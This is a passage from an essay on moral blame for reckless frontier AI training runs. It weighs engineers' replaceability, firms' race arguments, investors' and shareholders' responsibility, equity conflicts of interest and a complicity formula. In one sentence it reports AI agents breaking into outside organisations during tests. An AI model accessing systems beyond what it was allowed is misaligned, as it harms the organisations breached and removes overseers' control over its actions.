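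Arendt also describes people who refused to take part. In a passage that Barmé (2019) reprints in *Xu Zhangrun vs. Tsinghua University*, she says they refused because they could not otherwise have lived with themselves, not because they expected to change the world. Glover might say they cared too much about their own virtue. That criticism holds only if refusing makes things worse for someone else, which it does not when a replacement would do identical work.

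International judges have considered the excuse that a crime would have happened anyway in a case that also involved a threat of death. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb Army, helped execute unarmed Muslim men after the fall of Srebrenica. He said that refusing could not have prevented the executions and that he would have been killed too, according to Crimes of War's *Prosecutor v. Erdemovic*. ICTY's *Erdemović Case* (1997), a press release from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reports that most of the appeal judges held that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who has killed innocent people. An abstract of the case, *Prosecutor v. Erdemović (Sentencing Appeal)* (2021), lists whether the crime would have happened anyway among the issues that duress raised. Since the rule applied even to a soldier who said he would have been killed, it offers little comfort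 to an engineer who would lose a salary by refusing.

### What one refusal could be worth

Even a very small effect on the run could matter a great deal. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and that no other run would replace this one if the firm cancelled it. If one engineer's refusal lowers the chance of the run by 0.1 percentage points, the reduction in expected deaths is:

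0.001 × 0.02 × 8 billion = 160,000

Suppose a training run would cause 160 million expected deaths. If one person's refusal to work on it lowered the chance of the run by only 1 in 100,000, the refusal would still prevent 1,600 expected deaths. It would prevent less than one expected death only if it lowered that chance by less than 1 in 160 million. People who say that refusing would make "practically no difference" rarely mean an effect that small.

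The 0.1 points is an assumption. Counting only the number of engineers might give a much lower figure, because one refusal rarely leaves a training run exactly one engineer short. But a refusal may also leave a post empty for months or start one of Glover's spirals.

It may also delay the run, and delays come in degrees. Glover imagines a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village where each of a hundred people has a plate of a hundred beans. Instead of each robbing one villager of lunch, each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but everyone goes hungry. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each contributor is answerable for a fraction of it, not for zero. If 100 engineers together bring a run forward by 100 days, each can't claim to have brought it forward by none. (Whether a delay saves lives depends on what people do with the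 time.)

The same arithmetic applies to credit for making the run safer. If the run is certain to go ahead and a researcher's work cuts its risk from 2% to 1.998%, she has prevented 160,000 expected deaths. But safety researchers can be replaceable too. If the next candidate would have achieved nine tenths of that reduction, she is responsible for preventing only 16,000 of those expected deaths.

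People don't always apply the discount for being replaceable evenly. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre observes that people who work in finance in order to give money away can feel wholly responsible for the good they do while treating responsibility for the harm as shared. An engineer who says that the training run would happen without them, but that its safety depends on them, may be right about both, since many people may be able to write the training code while very few can spot its flaws. But both claims flatter the engineer, which is a reason to be suspicious of them, and each needs evidence.

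The most doubtful assumption in the calculation is that nothing replaces the cancelled run. If there is a 90% chance that a rival carries out an equally dangerous run instead, the engineer's refusal prevents 16,000 expected deaths, not 160,000. If that chance stays the same but the rival's run would carry a 3% risk, the refusal adds 56,000 expected deaths.

### How replaceable the engineers are

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, did much to popularise the idea that people should ask who would otherwise do their job, but later put less weight on this question. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think* (Todd, 2015) that when someone turns down a skilled job, often nobody fills it, because there is no suitable substitute. People who are well suited to a job are also harder to replace. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a potential employer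 what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and an engineer could ask this before claiming to be replaceable.

The pay offered to some AI researchers is some evidence that they are hard to replace, since firms don't offer very large sums for work the next applicant would do just as well. Sam Altman said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The following month, the *New York Times* reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

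This evidence is limited because Altman was talking about a competitor and the offers went to very few people. If a slightly better model is worth billions, a firm may also pay a fortune for a researcher who is only slightly better than the next. High pay therefore shows that the firm expects the difference to be valuable, not that the run would fail without that person. Even so, an engineer with common skills can more plausibly claim to be replaceable than a star researcher who has just persuaded a firm that nobody else could do the job.

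AI may be making some of the work easier to replace. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind the September figures.

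If AI took over a quarter of the work in the standing case, so that the run needed 45 engineers instead of 60, it would take 56 refusals to stop it, not 41. That would weaken the engineers' collective power but not the chief executive's. But an engineer who directs a large amount of automated work may be harder to replace than one who used to write the code by hand. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its AI agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). And engineers who build the tools that make their colleagues' refusals ineffective can't easily cite that ineffectiveness as an excuse for not refusing themselves.

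The belief that one is replaceable can also be self-fulfilling. If each of the 100 engineers joins because they expect the other 99 to go ahead, every prediction turns out to be correct, even though any 41 of them could have stopped the run by refusing. Glover ends his paper by suggesting, half in jest, that people should sometimes keep quiet about the "it makes no difference" argument when it is sound. A chief executive who wants the run to go ahead has the opposite incentive, to remind staff how many people have applied for their jobs.

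### When the whole firm says it

Governments and companies use the same defence. In 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that if Britain closed its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply", a remark that Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes. A frontier AI firm can say that if it stops, less careful rivals will build the system anyway. For this to justify the run, four things have to be true:

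1. If the firm stops, a rival will build a comparable system at about the same time.
2. The rival's system would be more dangerous.
3. By going ahead, the firm makes it less likely that the rival builds its system, or makes that system safer.
4. The firm has no less dangerous way to get the same result, such as an agreement to slow down together.

There is good evidence that rival firms are close to one another. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* in September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. If a leading firm stopped, a rival would therefore probably build something comparable before long, though not necessarily on the same schedule.

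It is much less clear that the rivals are more dangerous. Every firm can believe it is the careful one, but they can't all be right. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. An outsider could not confidently say from these incidents which firm is more careful, though they don't prove that the two are equally careless. An insider has reasons to be biased.

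Firms tend to overlook how their own run affects the rival. In the earlier example, where the firm's run carries a 2% risk and the rival's 3%, the total risk rises to about 4.9% if both go ahead. To bring the total below the rival's 3%, the firm's run needs more than about a two-thirds chance of keeping the rival out. If competition also leads the rival to cut its testing, raising its risk to 4%, the firm needs about a three-quarters chance. Few if any frontier model releases seem to have persuaded a serious competitor to give up.

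A defender of the firm could say that being at the frontier gives it influence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). OpenAI might well have ignored Amodei if Anthropic had been a minor firm. But this argument supports staying near the frontier, which may not require any particular training run, and OpenAI was responding to a promise of restraint.

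That exchange is also some evidence, though not strong, that firms can reach agreements. Promising to admit evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a run, and not every rival agreed. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he also said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

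The main reply to the race argument is that firms help to create the race by taking part in it. Under the policy it loosened in February, Anthropic won't pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. If its competitors reason the same way, each firm's progress gives the others a reason to continue, and each can truthfully say that the others won't stop. The firms are then like the 100 engineers who all joined because they expected the rest to, except that there are only a handful of leading firms, so each has far more effect on what the others do. That makes it much less believable that one firm's decision makes no difference.

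This reply doesn't show that a firm should stop alone. A firm that did might lose its place to a worse competitor and persuade nobody, like the country in Glover's example that disarms by itself. But a chief executive who sincerely accepts the race argument should regard the race as a misfortune and try to end it, for example by offering publicly to stop if named rivals do and by letting outsiders check. One who makes no such effort is using the race as an excuse. On Gardner's view, a chief executive who approves the run for market share and thinks of the rivals only when someone objects can't use the argument either.

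The race argument could be a stronger defense for the engineers than their own replaceability. If it succeeds, the run lowers the total risk and may not be reckless, so there may be no wrong for them to be complicit in. An engineer who says only that a colleague would have taken the job gives no reason to think the run is any safer.

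## Financial stake: supplying capital, holding control and taking profit

When someone sells a share in a large listed company, a buyer usually takes it within seconds. An investor can therefore claim to be replaceable with far more confidence than an engineer whose post might stay empty. But besides supplying money, investors may also have power over the firm's decisions and profit from them, though one person need not do all three. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors have control but no share of the profits, and someone who inherits shares may profit without having paid the firm anything.

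### Where the money goes

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows the difference between paying a firm and paying another shareholder. On the evening of 18 November, the company set a price of $83 a share, at which it and its existing holders sold about 980 million shares. About 956 million were new, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion. Existing holders sold the rest and received roughly $2 billion. Trading opened the next day at $111.50, and people who bought at that price paid other shareholders rather than Anthropic.

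Small savers can be on either side of this line. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors, so they may have supplied as much as $16 billion.

People who buy from other shareholders still help the firm indirectly, because their demand keeps the share price up and lets the firm raise more money from each new share it sells later. Whether this matters for blame depends on the size of the effect, which economists have tried to measure by studying what happens when investors sell.

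*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) examines divestment, the practice of selling shares in companies one disapproves of. Sellers must accept a lower price to attract buyers, which raises the firm's cost of capital (the return it must offer investors), so fewer of its projects are worth funding. The size of this effect depends on how much money belongs to investors who care, how much of the economy they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. If they move much like the rest of the market, buyers take on little extra risk by holding more of them and need only a small discount.

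*Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview with Berk, reports that socially conscious investors held about 2% of US stock market wealth. Berk and van Binsbergen's model predicted that divestment by these investors would raise the cost of capital by 0.0035 percentage points, or by 0.08 points using a trade group's much higher estimate of their wealth. Raising it by a full point would require at least 86% of investors to hold only "clean" stocks. Berk and van Binsbergen also could not detect an effect on the cost of capital of companies whose social or environmental status had changed.

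For a firm raising $80 billion, the two estimates come to about $2.8 million and $64 million a year. Anthropic had $69.8 billion in purchase and lease payments due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Neither sum would therefore determine whether it trained a model.

These estimates do not cover an investor who puts new money into a private company, as the investor in the standing case does by supplying a tenth of the funding. There may be only a few others willing and able to invest that much, and finding one can take months. If nobody replaces the money in time, the firm has to shrink the run or postpone it.

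Selling shares also doesn't change what an investor has already funded. An investor who paid for a training run and sold a year later has the same connection to that run as one who kept the shares, though the one who kept them also has whatever influence comes with them.

### When voting does more than selling

Berk thinks concerned investors should buy shares and use their votes. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models when this is good advice. In the model, a firm does harm worth *h* to the rest of the world and could avoid it at a cost of *d*. Shareholders give other people's welfare a weight λ between 0 (entirely selfish) and 1 (as much weight as their own).

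Suppose that cancelling a run would cost a firm's shareholders $100 billion and spare everyone else $500 billion of expected harm, a net gain of $400 billion.

1. A saver who owns a billionth of the firm would lose $100. She votes to cancel if λ × $400 billion is more than $100, which is true if she gives strangers even a four-billionth of the weight she gives herself.
2. A founder who owns 1% would lose $1 billion, and votes to cancel only if λ is more than 0.0025.

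If most shareholders own very little of the firm and care even slightly about others, a vote produces the best result for society. Selling works less well because selfish investors buy much of what the others sell. Selling can produce the best result only if everybody cares a good deal about others. If most investors are entirely selfish, a vote changes nothing and selling has only a weak effect. Selling can also do harm by pushing a firm into a clean-up that costs more than it is worth.

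The model assumes that shareholders get a binding vote on the question. At Anthropic, the founders' special share would outvote the public shareholders even if they all agreed. Dario Amodei also owns about 245 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth some $20 billion at the offer price. Savers would therefore lose almost no money by voting for caution, but the founders decide the outcome and have the most to lose. Even so, a λ of 0.0025 is not much to ask of a founder. The harder problem is that Broccardo and colleagues assume everyone knows how large the harm is, whereas people at frontier AI firms disagree about its size.

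### Control with and without votes

The four investors below might all own shares in the same firm, but their power over a training run differs enormously.

| Investor | Does the firm receive their money? | What they could do about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Lead investor with a board seat | Yes | Ask for the risk estimate, vote to dismiss the chief executive, refuse to fund the next round |
| Cloud or chip partner without votes | Yes | Decline to supply more computing, or attach conditions to it |
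| Other holder without votes | Only if the shares were new | Sell, or complain in public |
| Index-fund saver | Usually not | Choose another fund, or press the fund's manager to use its votes |

The lead investor is the most exposed to blame. A director can demand to see the 2% estimate, so not having read it is a poor excuse. The lead investor also chose to fund this particular firm, often after months of studying it.

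Votes are a poor measure of a cloud partner's power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Some of these partners influence the firm through their contracts. thezvi notes that Anthropic has promised to pay Google $111 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for computing, whether or not it uses it, in addition to its Amazon contract.

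A firm that owes this money must pay it even during a pause. Anthropic's total commitments came to about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A supplier that insists on payment regardless of use makes restraint more expensive, even if it casts no vote and does not want the firm to act recklessly. If it offered to suspend payments during a safety pause, it would make restraint less expensive and could fairly claim some credit for that.

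People who save through index funds have hardly any control over the firms they own. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. Millions of people would own a small part of the firm without having chosen it, and it would be unreasonable to blame them much for this. The fund's manager, however, decides how to vote the shares and may be to blame if it never questions the firm. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that funds could advertise their willingness to press companies on social issues, which would give savers an easy way to act on those issues.

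### How OpenAI's staff and investors reversed a board's decision

The table shows investors' formal powers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which held all the formal power there, fired Sam Altman, but people with little formal power got the decision reversed.

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and no investor had a right to a seat on it, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to take up that offer unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

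The board could dismiss a chief executive but could not make anyone work for the firm afterwards. Microsoft had computing power and could hire the staff, so their threat to leave was credible. A partner with that much leverage can't defend itself over a reckless training run by saying it had no votes.

The letter also weakens the excuse that engineers can't coordinate. In the standing case, 41 refusals out of 100 would stop the run, and at OpenAI more than 90% of the staff joined a collective threat within a few days. But that threat was probably unusually easy to make. Signatories had another job waiting, and most of their colleagues were signing too. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and which the crisis had put in doubt. Engineers who refused to work on a lucrative run would instead be acting against their financial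 interest. The signatories' financial stake doesn't prove that money motivated them. They may simply have thought the board was wrong, and they had some reason to, given how little it explained.

### Who controls the two firms in late 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the directors and received about a quarter of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The change also removed the limit on investors' returns, which OpenAI had originally set at 100 times the investment for its first backers.

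OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner's (2026) *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, later said it would be ready to list in 2027.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has divided control between its founders and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and has to act through the directors it chooses. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have votes on certain special matters,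 almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's rules therefore give employees some formal power, while OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board.

*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says these arrangements insulate the company from investor pressure. They reduce the blame that public shareholders could bear for a reckless run, but they also weaken an excuse for the founders. A chief executive whom shareholders could remove might say that investors would have punished a delay. Anthropic's founders can't say this as convincingly, particularly since Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Computing bills also create business pressure, but the founders agreed to them.

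### Investing to make a firm safer

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has warned for years about extinction from AI, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He has said he makes such investments to argue for safety from the inside and to take the place of investors who care less about it. He has also expressed doubts, describing Anthropic in 2023 as both a welcome safety-focused company and a case of proliferation. That year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

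The argument that an investor took a more careless person's place works only if the funding round would have filled without him. In that case his money added nothing to the firm's resources, and a more cautious person got the influence. If the round would have failed, his money helped to create another competitor at the frontier. He can't know for certain which is true, but he can learn a good deal by asking whether the firm has other offers. On Gardner's account, an investor in Tallinn's position may defend his decision by pointing to the careless investor he kept out, because keeping that person out was his reason for investing.

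This kind of influence also fades as a firm raises more money. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised about $141 billion, of which the 2021 round was less than a thousandth. An investor who wants to make a firm safer probably has the most leverage before investing, when the firm may accept conditions such as a board seat or a right to see risk estimates. An investor who asks for no conditions and relies on friendly conversations afterwards has a much weaker claim to have made anything safer.

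### Profiting from a wrong

Daniel Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* that people who gain from a wrong they did not help bring about can still owe something to its victims. He imagines four people on an island who live by growing a root crop. Each needs 200 kilos a year. A works from dawn to dusk and usually grows 700 kilos, while B, C and D do the minimum and usually grow 200 each. D secretly tries to divert the underground river to her own land, but she is a bad engineer and the water goes to B's land instead. At harvest A has her usual 700 kilos, B has 400, and C and D have nothing. D kills herself, and C will starve unless someone gives her 200 kilos.

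Neither A nor B did anything wrong. The philosopher David Miller proposed four connections that can make someone responsible for helping: having caused the problem, being to blame for it, being able to fix it, and belonging to the same community as the victim. Only the ability to help applies here, and by that test A is responsible, because A has the most food. Butt thinks B should help C instead, because B has a surplus only because of what D did to C. He therefore adds benefit as a fifth connection, which *may* create a duty depending on the other circumstances. He also argues that beneficiaries can owe compensation even when the victim is not destitute.

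Philosophers dispute how far this principle extends. Barry and Wiens (2014) argue that its defenders have neglected cases where charging the beneficiary is implausible. For instance, a locksmith who gets more work after a wave of burglaries doesn't seem to owe his extra earnings to the victims. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that the leading explanations of the duty would also oblige victims of historic injustice not to refuse a transfer from its beneficiaries, which is hard to believe. Butt himself acknowledges, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, that defenders of the principle have to explain which benefits create duties.

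The principle has a gap for catastrophic risk. Butt defines victims as people whom someone has both wronged and harmed. A safe run probably harms few people, even if it wrongs billions, so shareholders who made a fortune from it would have no victims to repay. Extinction would leave none either. Repair matters in cases between these two, such as a cyberattack by an escaped system that shuts down hospitals. An index-fund saver whose pension grew because of the run that produced the system would then be in B's position, and might owe the victims some of that growth without being to blame. An investor who bought in knowing about the 2% estimate is less like B, because B had no say in where the water went.

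Gardner warns against confusing this debt with complicity. He gives the example of multinational companies that raise their profits by using roads and ports a country had built with slave labour. He thinks these companies arguably do wrong by compounding someone else's wrong, and that this can be called a kind of complicity, but that the label can mislead. The original wrong was done before they profited from it. The warning matters most for shareholders who bought after the run. Those who bought new shares beforehand, hoping to profit from the run, are answerable for supplying the money, even if they lost it all.

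### Capped losses

Limited liability caps shareholders' losses but not their gains. A shareholder can lose the value of the shares but owes nothing more if the company can't pay for the damage it has done. The rule has a good purpose, because without it few people would risk their savings on a company run by strangers.

It works badly when the possible damage far exceeds the company's value. Suppose a disaster kills a million people and a court values each life at $10 million. The damages would be $10 trillion, about five times Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading. The victims would have to bear most of that loss themselves.

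This changes which risks look worth taking. A firm worth $2 trillion might consider a run with a 98% chance of adding $200 billion to its value and a 2% chance of causing that disaster and bankrupting the firm.

- The shareholders expect to gain 98% of $200 billion, or $196 billion, and to lose 2% of $2 trillion, or $40 billion. They come out $156 billion ahead.
- If they also had to cover the $10 trillion of damage, they would expect to lose another $200 billion, and would come out $44 billion behind.

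The calculation leaves out benefits to customers, which could be large, but it still shows how a run can be a good investment while posing a terrible risk. In 1991 the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay for such harms in proportion to their holdings. This would cost a small saver very little but would give large investors a strong reason to ask about safety.

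Even that would not make investors pay for extinction. As thezvi remarks, a company's shares and bonds perform identically if everyone dies. The same is true of shares in a careful firm and a reckless one, so traders have no financial reason to price the difference. Most investors presumably care about extinction because they would die too, but their portfolios give them no incentive to prevent it.

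The legal limit on shareholders' liability does not limit how much blame they deserve. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups have sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If the groups win, shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. A large investor who had read the same warnings, supplied the money and asked for no safeguards would still deserve considerable blame.

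### Whether employees should hold equity

Employees of frontier AI firms often receive much of their pay in shares. Suppose two engineers do identical work on the run, one for cash and the other partly for shares. The second engineer's shares may carry a few votes, and paying in shares leaves the firm a little more cash, but neither the votes nor the cash makes a noticeable difference to whether the run happens. Owning equity by itself therefore adds almost nothing to an engineer's blame.

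Owning shares can add to an engineer's blame through motive. An engineer who thinks a training run is reckless and stays for the shares is putting a fortune ahead of other people's safety. Staying for an equally large salary is no better, so the greed counts against the engineer whatever the form of pay. Unlike a salary, however, shares give their owner a reason to want every run to succeed commercially, including those the owner is supposed to judge.

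This makes biased judgement the most serious of the three worries, particularly for people whose findings could delay a product. A safety researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if her report cut the share price by a tenth. The shares might not change what she writes, but neither she nor anyone else can be sure of that.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on Claude's character, joined Anthropic in late 2025 hoping to do more good there than elsewhere. A critic asked online why he was comfortable taking equity, arguing that, as a basic precaution, someone in his job should not stand to lose huge sums by concluding that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and said it was worst among the firm's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He added that refusing equity would go far towards removing the conflict,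 although a salary can also discourage people from making trouble. He still planned to accept the shares and keep the decision under review. His reasons included the good that donations could do, his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects, and he acknowledged that not all of these were altruistic.

Another Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected their decisions. They could not remember thinking about it when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money, and thought that colleagues' opinions and a secure, prestigious job were much stronger sources of bias. Someone answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. That seems right, and having stronger biases is no reason to accept another that one could refuse.

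Planning to give the money away doesn't remove the bias either. Anthropic offered some early employees a three-to-one match on donated shares, for up to half of their equity. An employee who pledged $1 million of shares would direct $4 million to charity, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost the charities $400,000. Someone who cares about those charities could find that loss harder to ignore than one of their own.

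A better argument for holding shares is that they can make a warning more persuasive inside the firm. A researcher who asks colleagues to accept a delay can point out that she will lose money too. Outside the firm, though, her shares give sceptics a reason to dismiss what she says as marketing.

Wealth can also make it easier to leave, but only once employees own their shares and can sell them. Firms usually hand over equity in stages, and people who quit lose whatever has not yet vested. Jacob Coxon, for example, lost equity by leaving Anthropic in September 2026 before it had vested. After the listing, most holders had to wait up to 180 more days to sell, though staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite*). An employee who sells when allowed to is freer to leave and has less reason to care about the share price.

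Refusing equity can cost a researcher a lot of money, and if only safety researchers had to refuse it, some might move to capabilities work, a problem Carlsmith himself raised. Firms could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. Anthropic could afford to, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. It already wants the trustees who choose most of its directors to have no financial interest in the company, and the case for applying that rule to the people who test its models is at least as strong.

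## Combining the factors into a graded judgement

A safety researcher who owns shares may know more about a reckless training run than most of her colleagues, have some influence over it and stand to lose money if it stops. Her knowledge, authority and financial stake all affect how much she is to blame, but an overall judgement needs some way to combine them. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin propose treating blame for complicity as a function of how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing to it, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

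Four inputs could combine in many ways. An online summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the function out as a sum:

blame for complicity = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The calculations below use the summary's arithmetic. They measure blame before accounting for whether the contribution was justified overall, as Lepora and Goodin think it sometimes is.

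### What goes into each factor

Badness is a property of the wrong, so the person who does the worse thing is not always more to blame. In a case from *On complicity and compromise*, Jim shoots a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife if he does not. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because he acted freely and Jim acted under duress. An accomplice can therefore deserve blame even if the principal has an excuse. If someone falsified the risk estimate and the chief executive approved the run in good faith, the chief executive might have an excuse, but the person who falsified the estimate would not.

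Responsibility depends on whether people acted voluntarily, whether they knew they were contributing, and whether they knew that what they contributed to was wrong. Culpable ignorance counts as knowledge here. If any of the three conditions fails completely, responsibility and blame are both zero. In the summary's example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not to blame for it.

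*On complicity and compromise* divides contribution into several parts. One is centrality, the proportion of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by their probability, in which the person's act is necessary. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the run will use the firm's own chips and a 30% chance that it will use rented ones. An engineer whose software is necessary only on the firm's own chips has a centrality of 0.7. Lepora and Goodin judge centrality by what people could expect beforehand. A back-up assassin has some centrality even if the first assassin's shot turns out to be fatal, because the first gun might have jammed.

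Proximity means closeness in the chain of causes. The more choices and accidents that lie between an act and the wrong, the less certain it is that the act will lead to the wrong. An engineer who starts the training run is much closer to the wrong than an academic who published a training method three years earlier. A contribution also counts for more if nobody can reverse it. A firm can withdraw faulty code before a run, but it can't recall a model's files once strangers have downloaded them.

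The last main factor is a person's role in the plan. One scientist may help plan a nuclear bomb while another does technical work on it to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit, but only the first shaped the plan. Among people who follow a plan, some adopt it as their own and adjust their work to make it succeed, while others do exactly what it stipulates even when they can see it failing. An engineer who works all night to fix a fault in a training run contributes more than a colleague who notices the fault but leaves it because fixing it is not part of their job.

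### The standing case in numbers

All the values below are assumptions. The chief executive has read the 2% estimate and approves the run freely. The engineer knows what the work is for but has heard about the estimate only from colleagues. The investor knows less than either. Badness is 1 for everyone and shared purpose is 0, so each score is responsibility multiplied by contribution. The ranges in brackets show other values someone might reasonably choose.

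| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 1 (0.8–1) | 0.9 (0.7–1) | 0.90 (0.56–1.00) |
| Investor with a board seat | 0.6 (0.6–1) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 0.30 (0.18–0.70) |
| Investor without one | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 0.12 (0.03–0.36) |
| Engineer | 0.8 (0.4–1) | 0.1 (0.02–0.3) | 0.08 (0.01–0.30) |

The formula is meant for people who contribute to somebody else's wrong, so it fits the chief executive only if the firm is the principal wrongdoer and the chief executive contributes to what the firm does. If the chief executive is the principal, 0.90 is probably too low, since Lepora and Goodin think that committing a wrong is worse than contributing to one, other things being equal.

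The chief executive scores higher than both the engineer and the investor without a board seat throughout these ranges. The investor with a board seat could score higher than the chief executive only if the investor's values were near the top of their range and the chief executive's were near the bottom.

A small change in the estimates can reverse the ranking of the engineer and the investor without a board seat. Raising the engineer's contribution from 0.1 to 0.15 makes their scores equal, and nothing in the case shows which figure is right. So the formula gives no good reason to think either is more to blame than the other.

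A board seat gives an investor more power over the run, so it raises the investor's score whatever the other values are. It probably raises responsibility too, since a director can ask to see the risk estimate. If the investor's responsibility rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the score would rise from 0.30 to 0.45.

Blame varies a lot among people with the same job title. If the run depended on a training method that one engineer had designed for it, that engineer might have a responsibility of 1 and a contribution of 0.4. The resulting score of 0.40 is higher than the 0.30 for the investor on the board.

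### Sharing a purpose when nobody wants the harm

Whether people at the firm share the wrongdoer's purpose depends on which purpose we mean, because they all want to build the system but none of them wants a catastrophe.

Suppose "shared purpose" means sharing the purpose of building the system. An engineer who joined because AI might cure diseases could then have a shared purpose of 0.5, which would raise the blame score from 0.08 to 0.48. A colleague who does the same work for the salary, and doesn't care who gets hurt, would stay at 0.08. The idealist would be six times as much to blame, which can't be right.

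Lepora and Goodin seem to mean something narrower. In *On complicity and compromise*, accomplices are worse than others if they approve of the wrongdoing and share the wrongdoer's *wrongful* purposes. Building a powerful AI system is not wrongful in itself, even if building it recklessly is. But if the purpose has to be the harm, nobody at the firm shares it, and this half of the formula would be useless for almost any reckless project.

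Shared purpose is better understood as sharing the aim that makes the run reckless, which is to go ahead despite the risk. An engineer who lobbies to start before the safety tests finish shares that aim to some degree. If their shared purpose is set at 0.2, their score rises from 0.08 to 0.24. An engineer who wants the system built only if the tests go well does not share it, however enthusiastic they are about the technology.

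People often act for several purposes at once, so *On complicity and compromise* treats shared purpose as a matter of degree. An employee may want both to build a safe system and to beat a rival. We can learn which purpose matters more to the employee by asking what they would do if a failed test meant the rival would launch first.

The second half of the formula also has a flaw unrelated to AI, which is that it leaves out badness. Fully sharing the purpose of someone who parks illegally therefore adds as much blame as fully sharing a murderer's. The scale for shared purpose would have to account for how bad the purpose is.

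### Whether blame shrinks as the firm grows

If 60 engineers work on the run and each scores 0.08, their scores total 4.8, more than five times the chief executive's 0.90. That total would make no sense if every wrong came with a fixed amount of blame to divide, which is the assumption behind Shapley value calculations.

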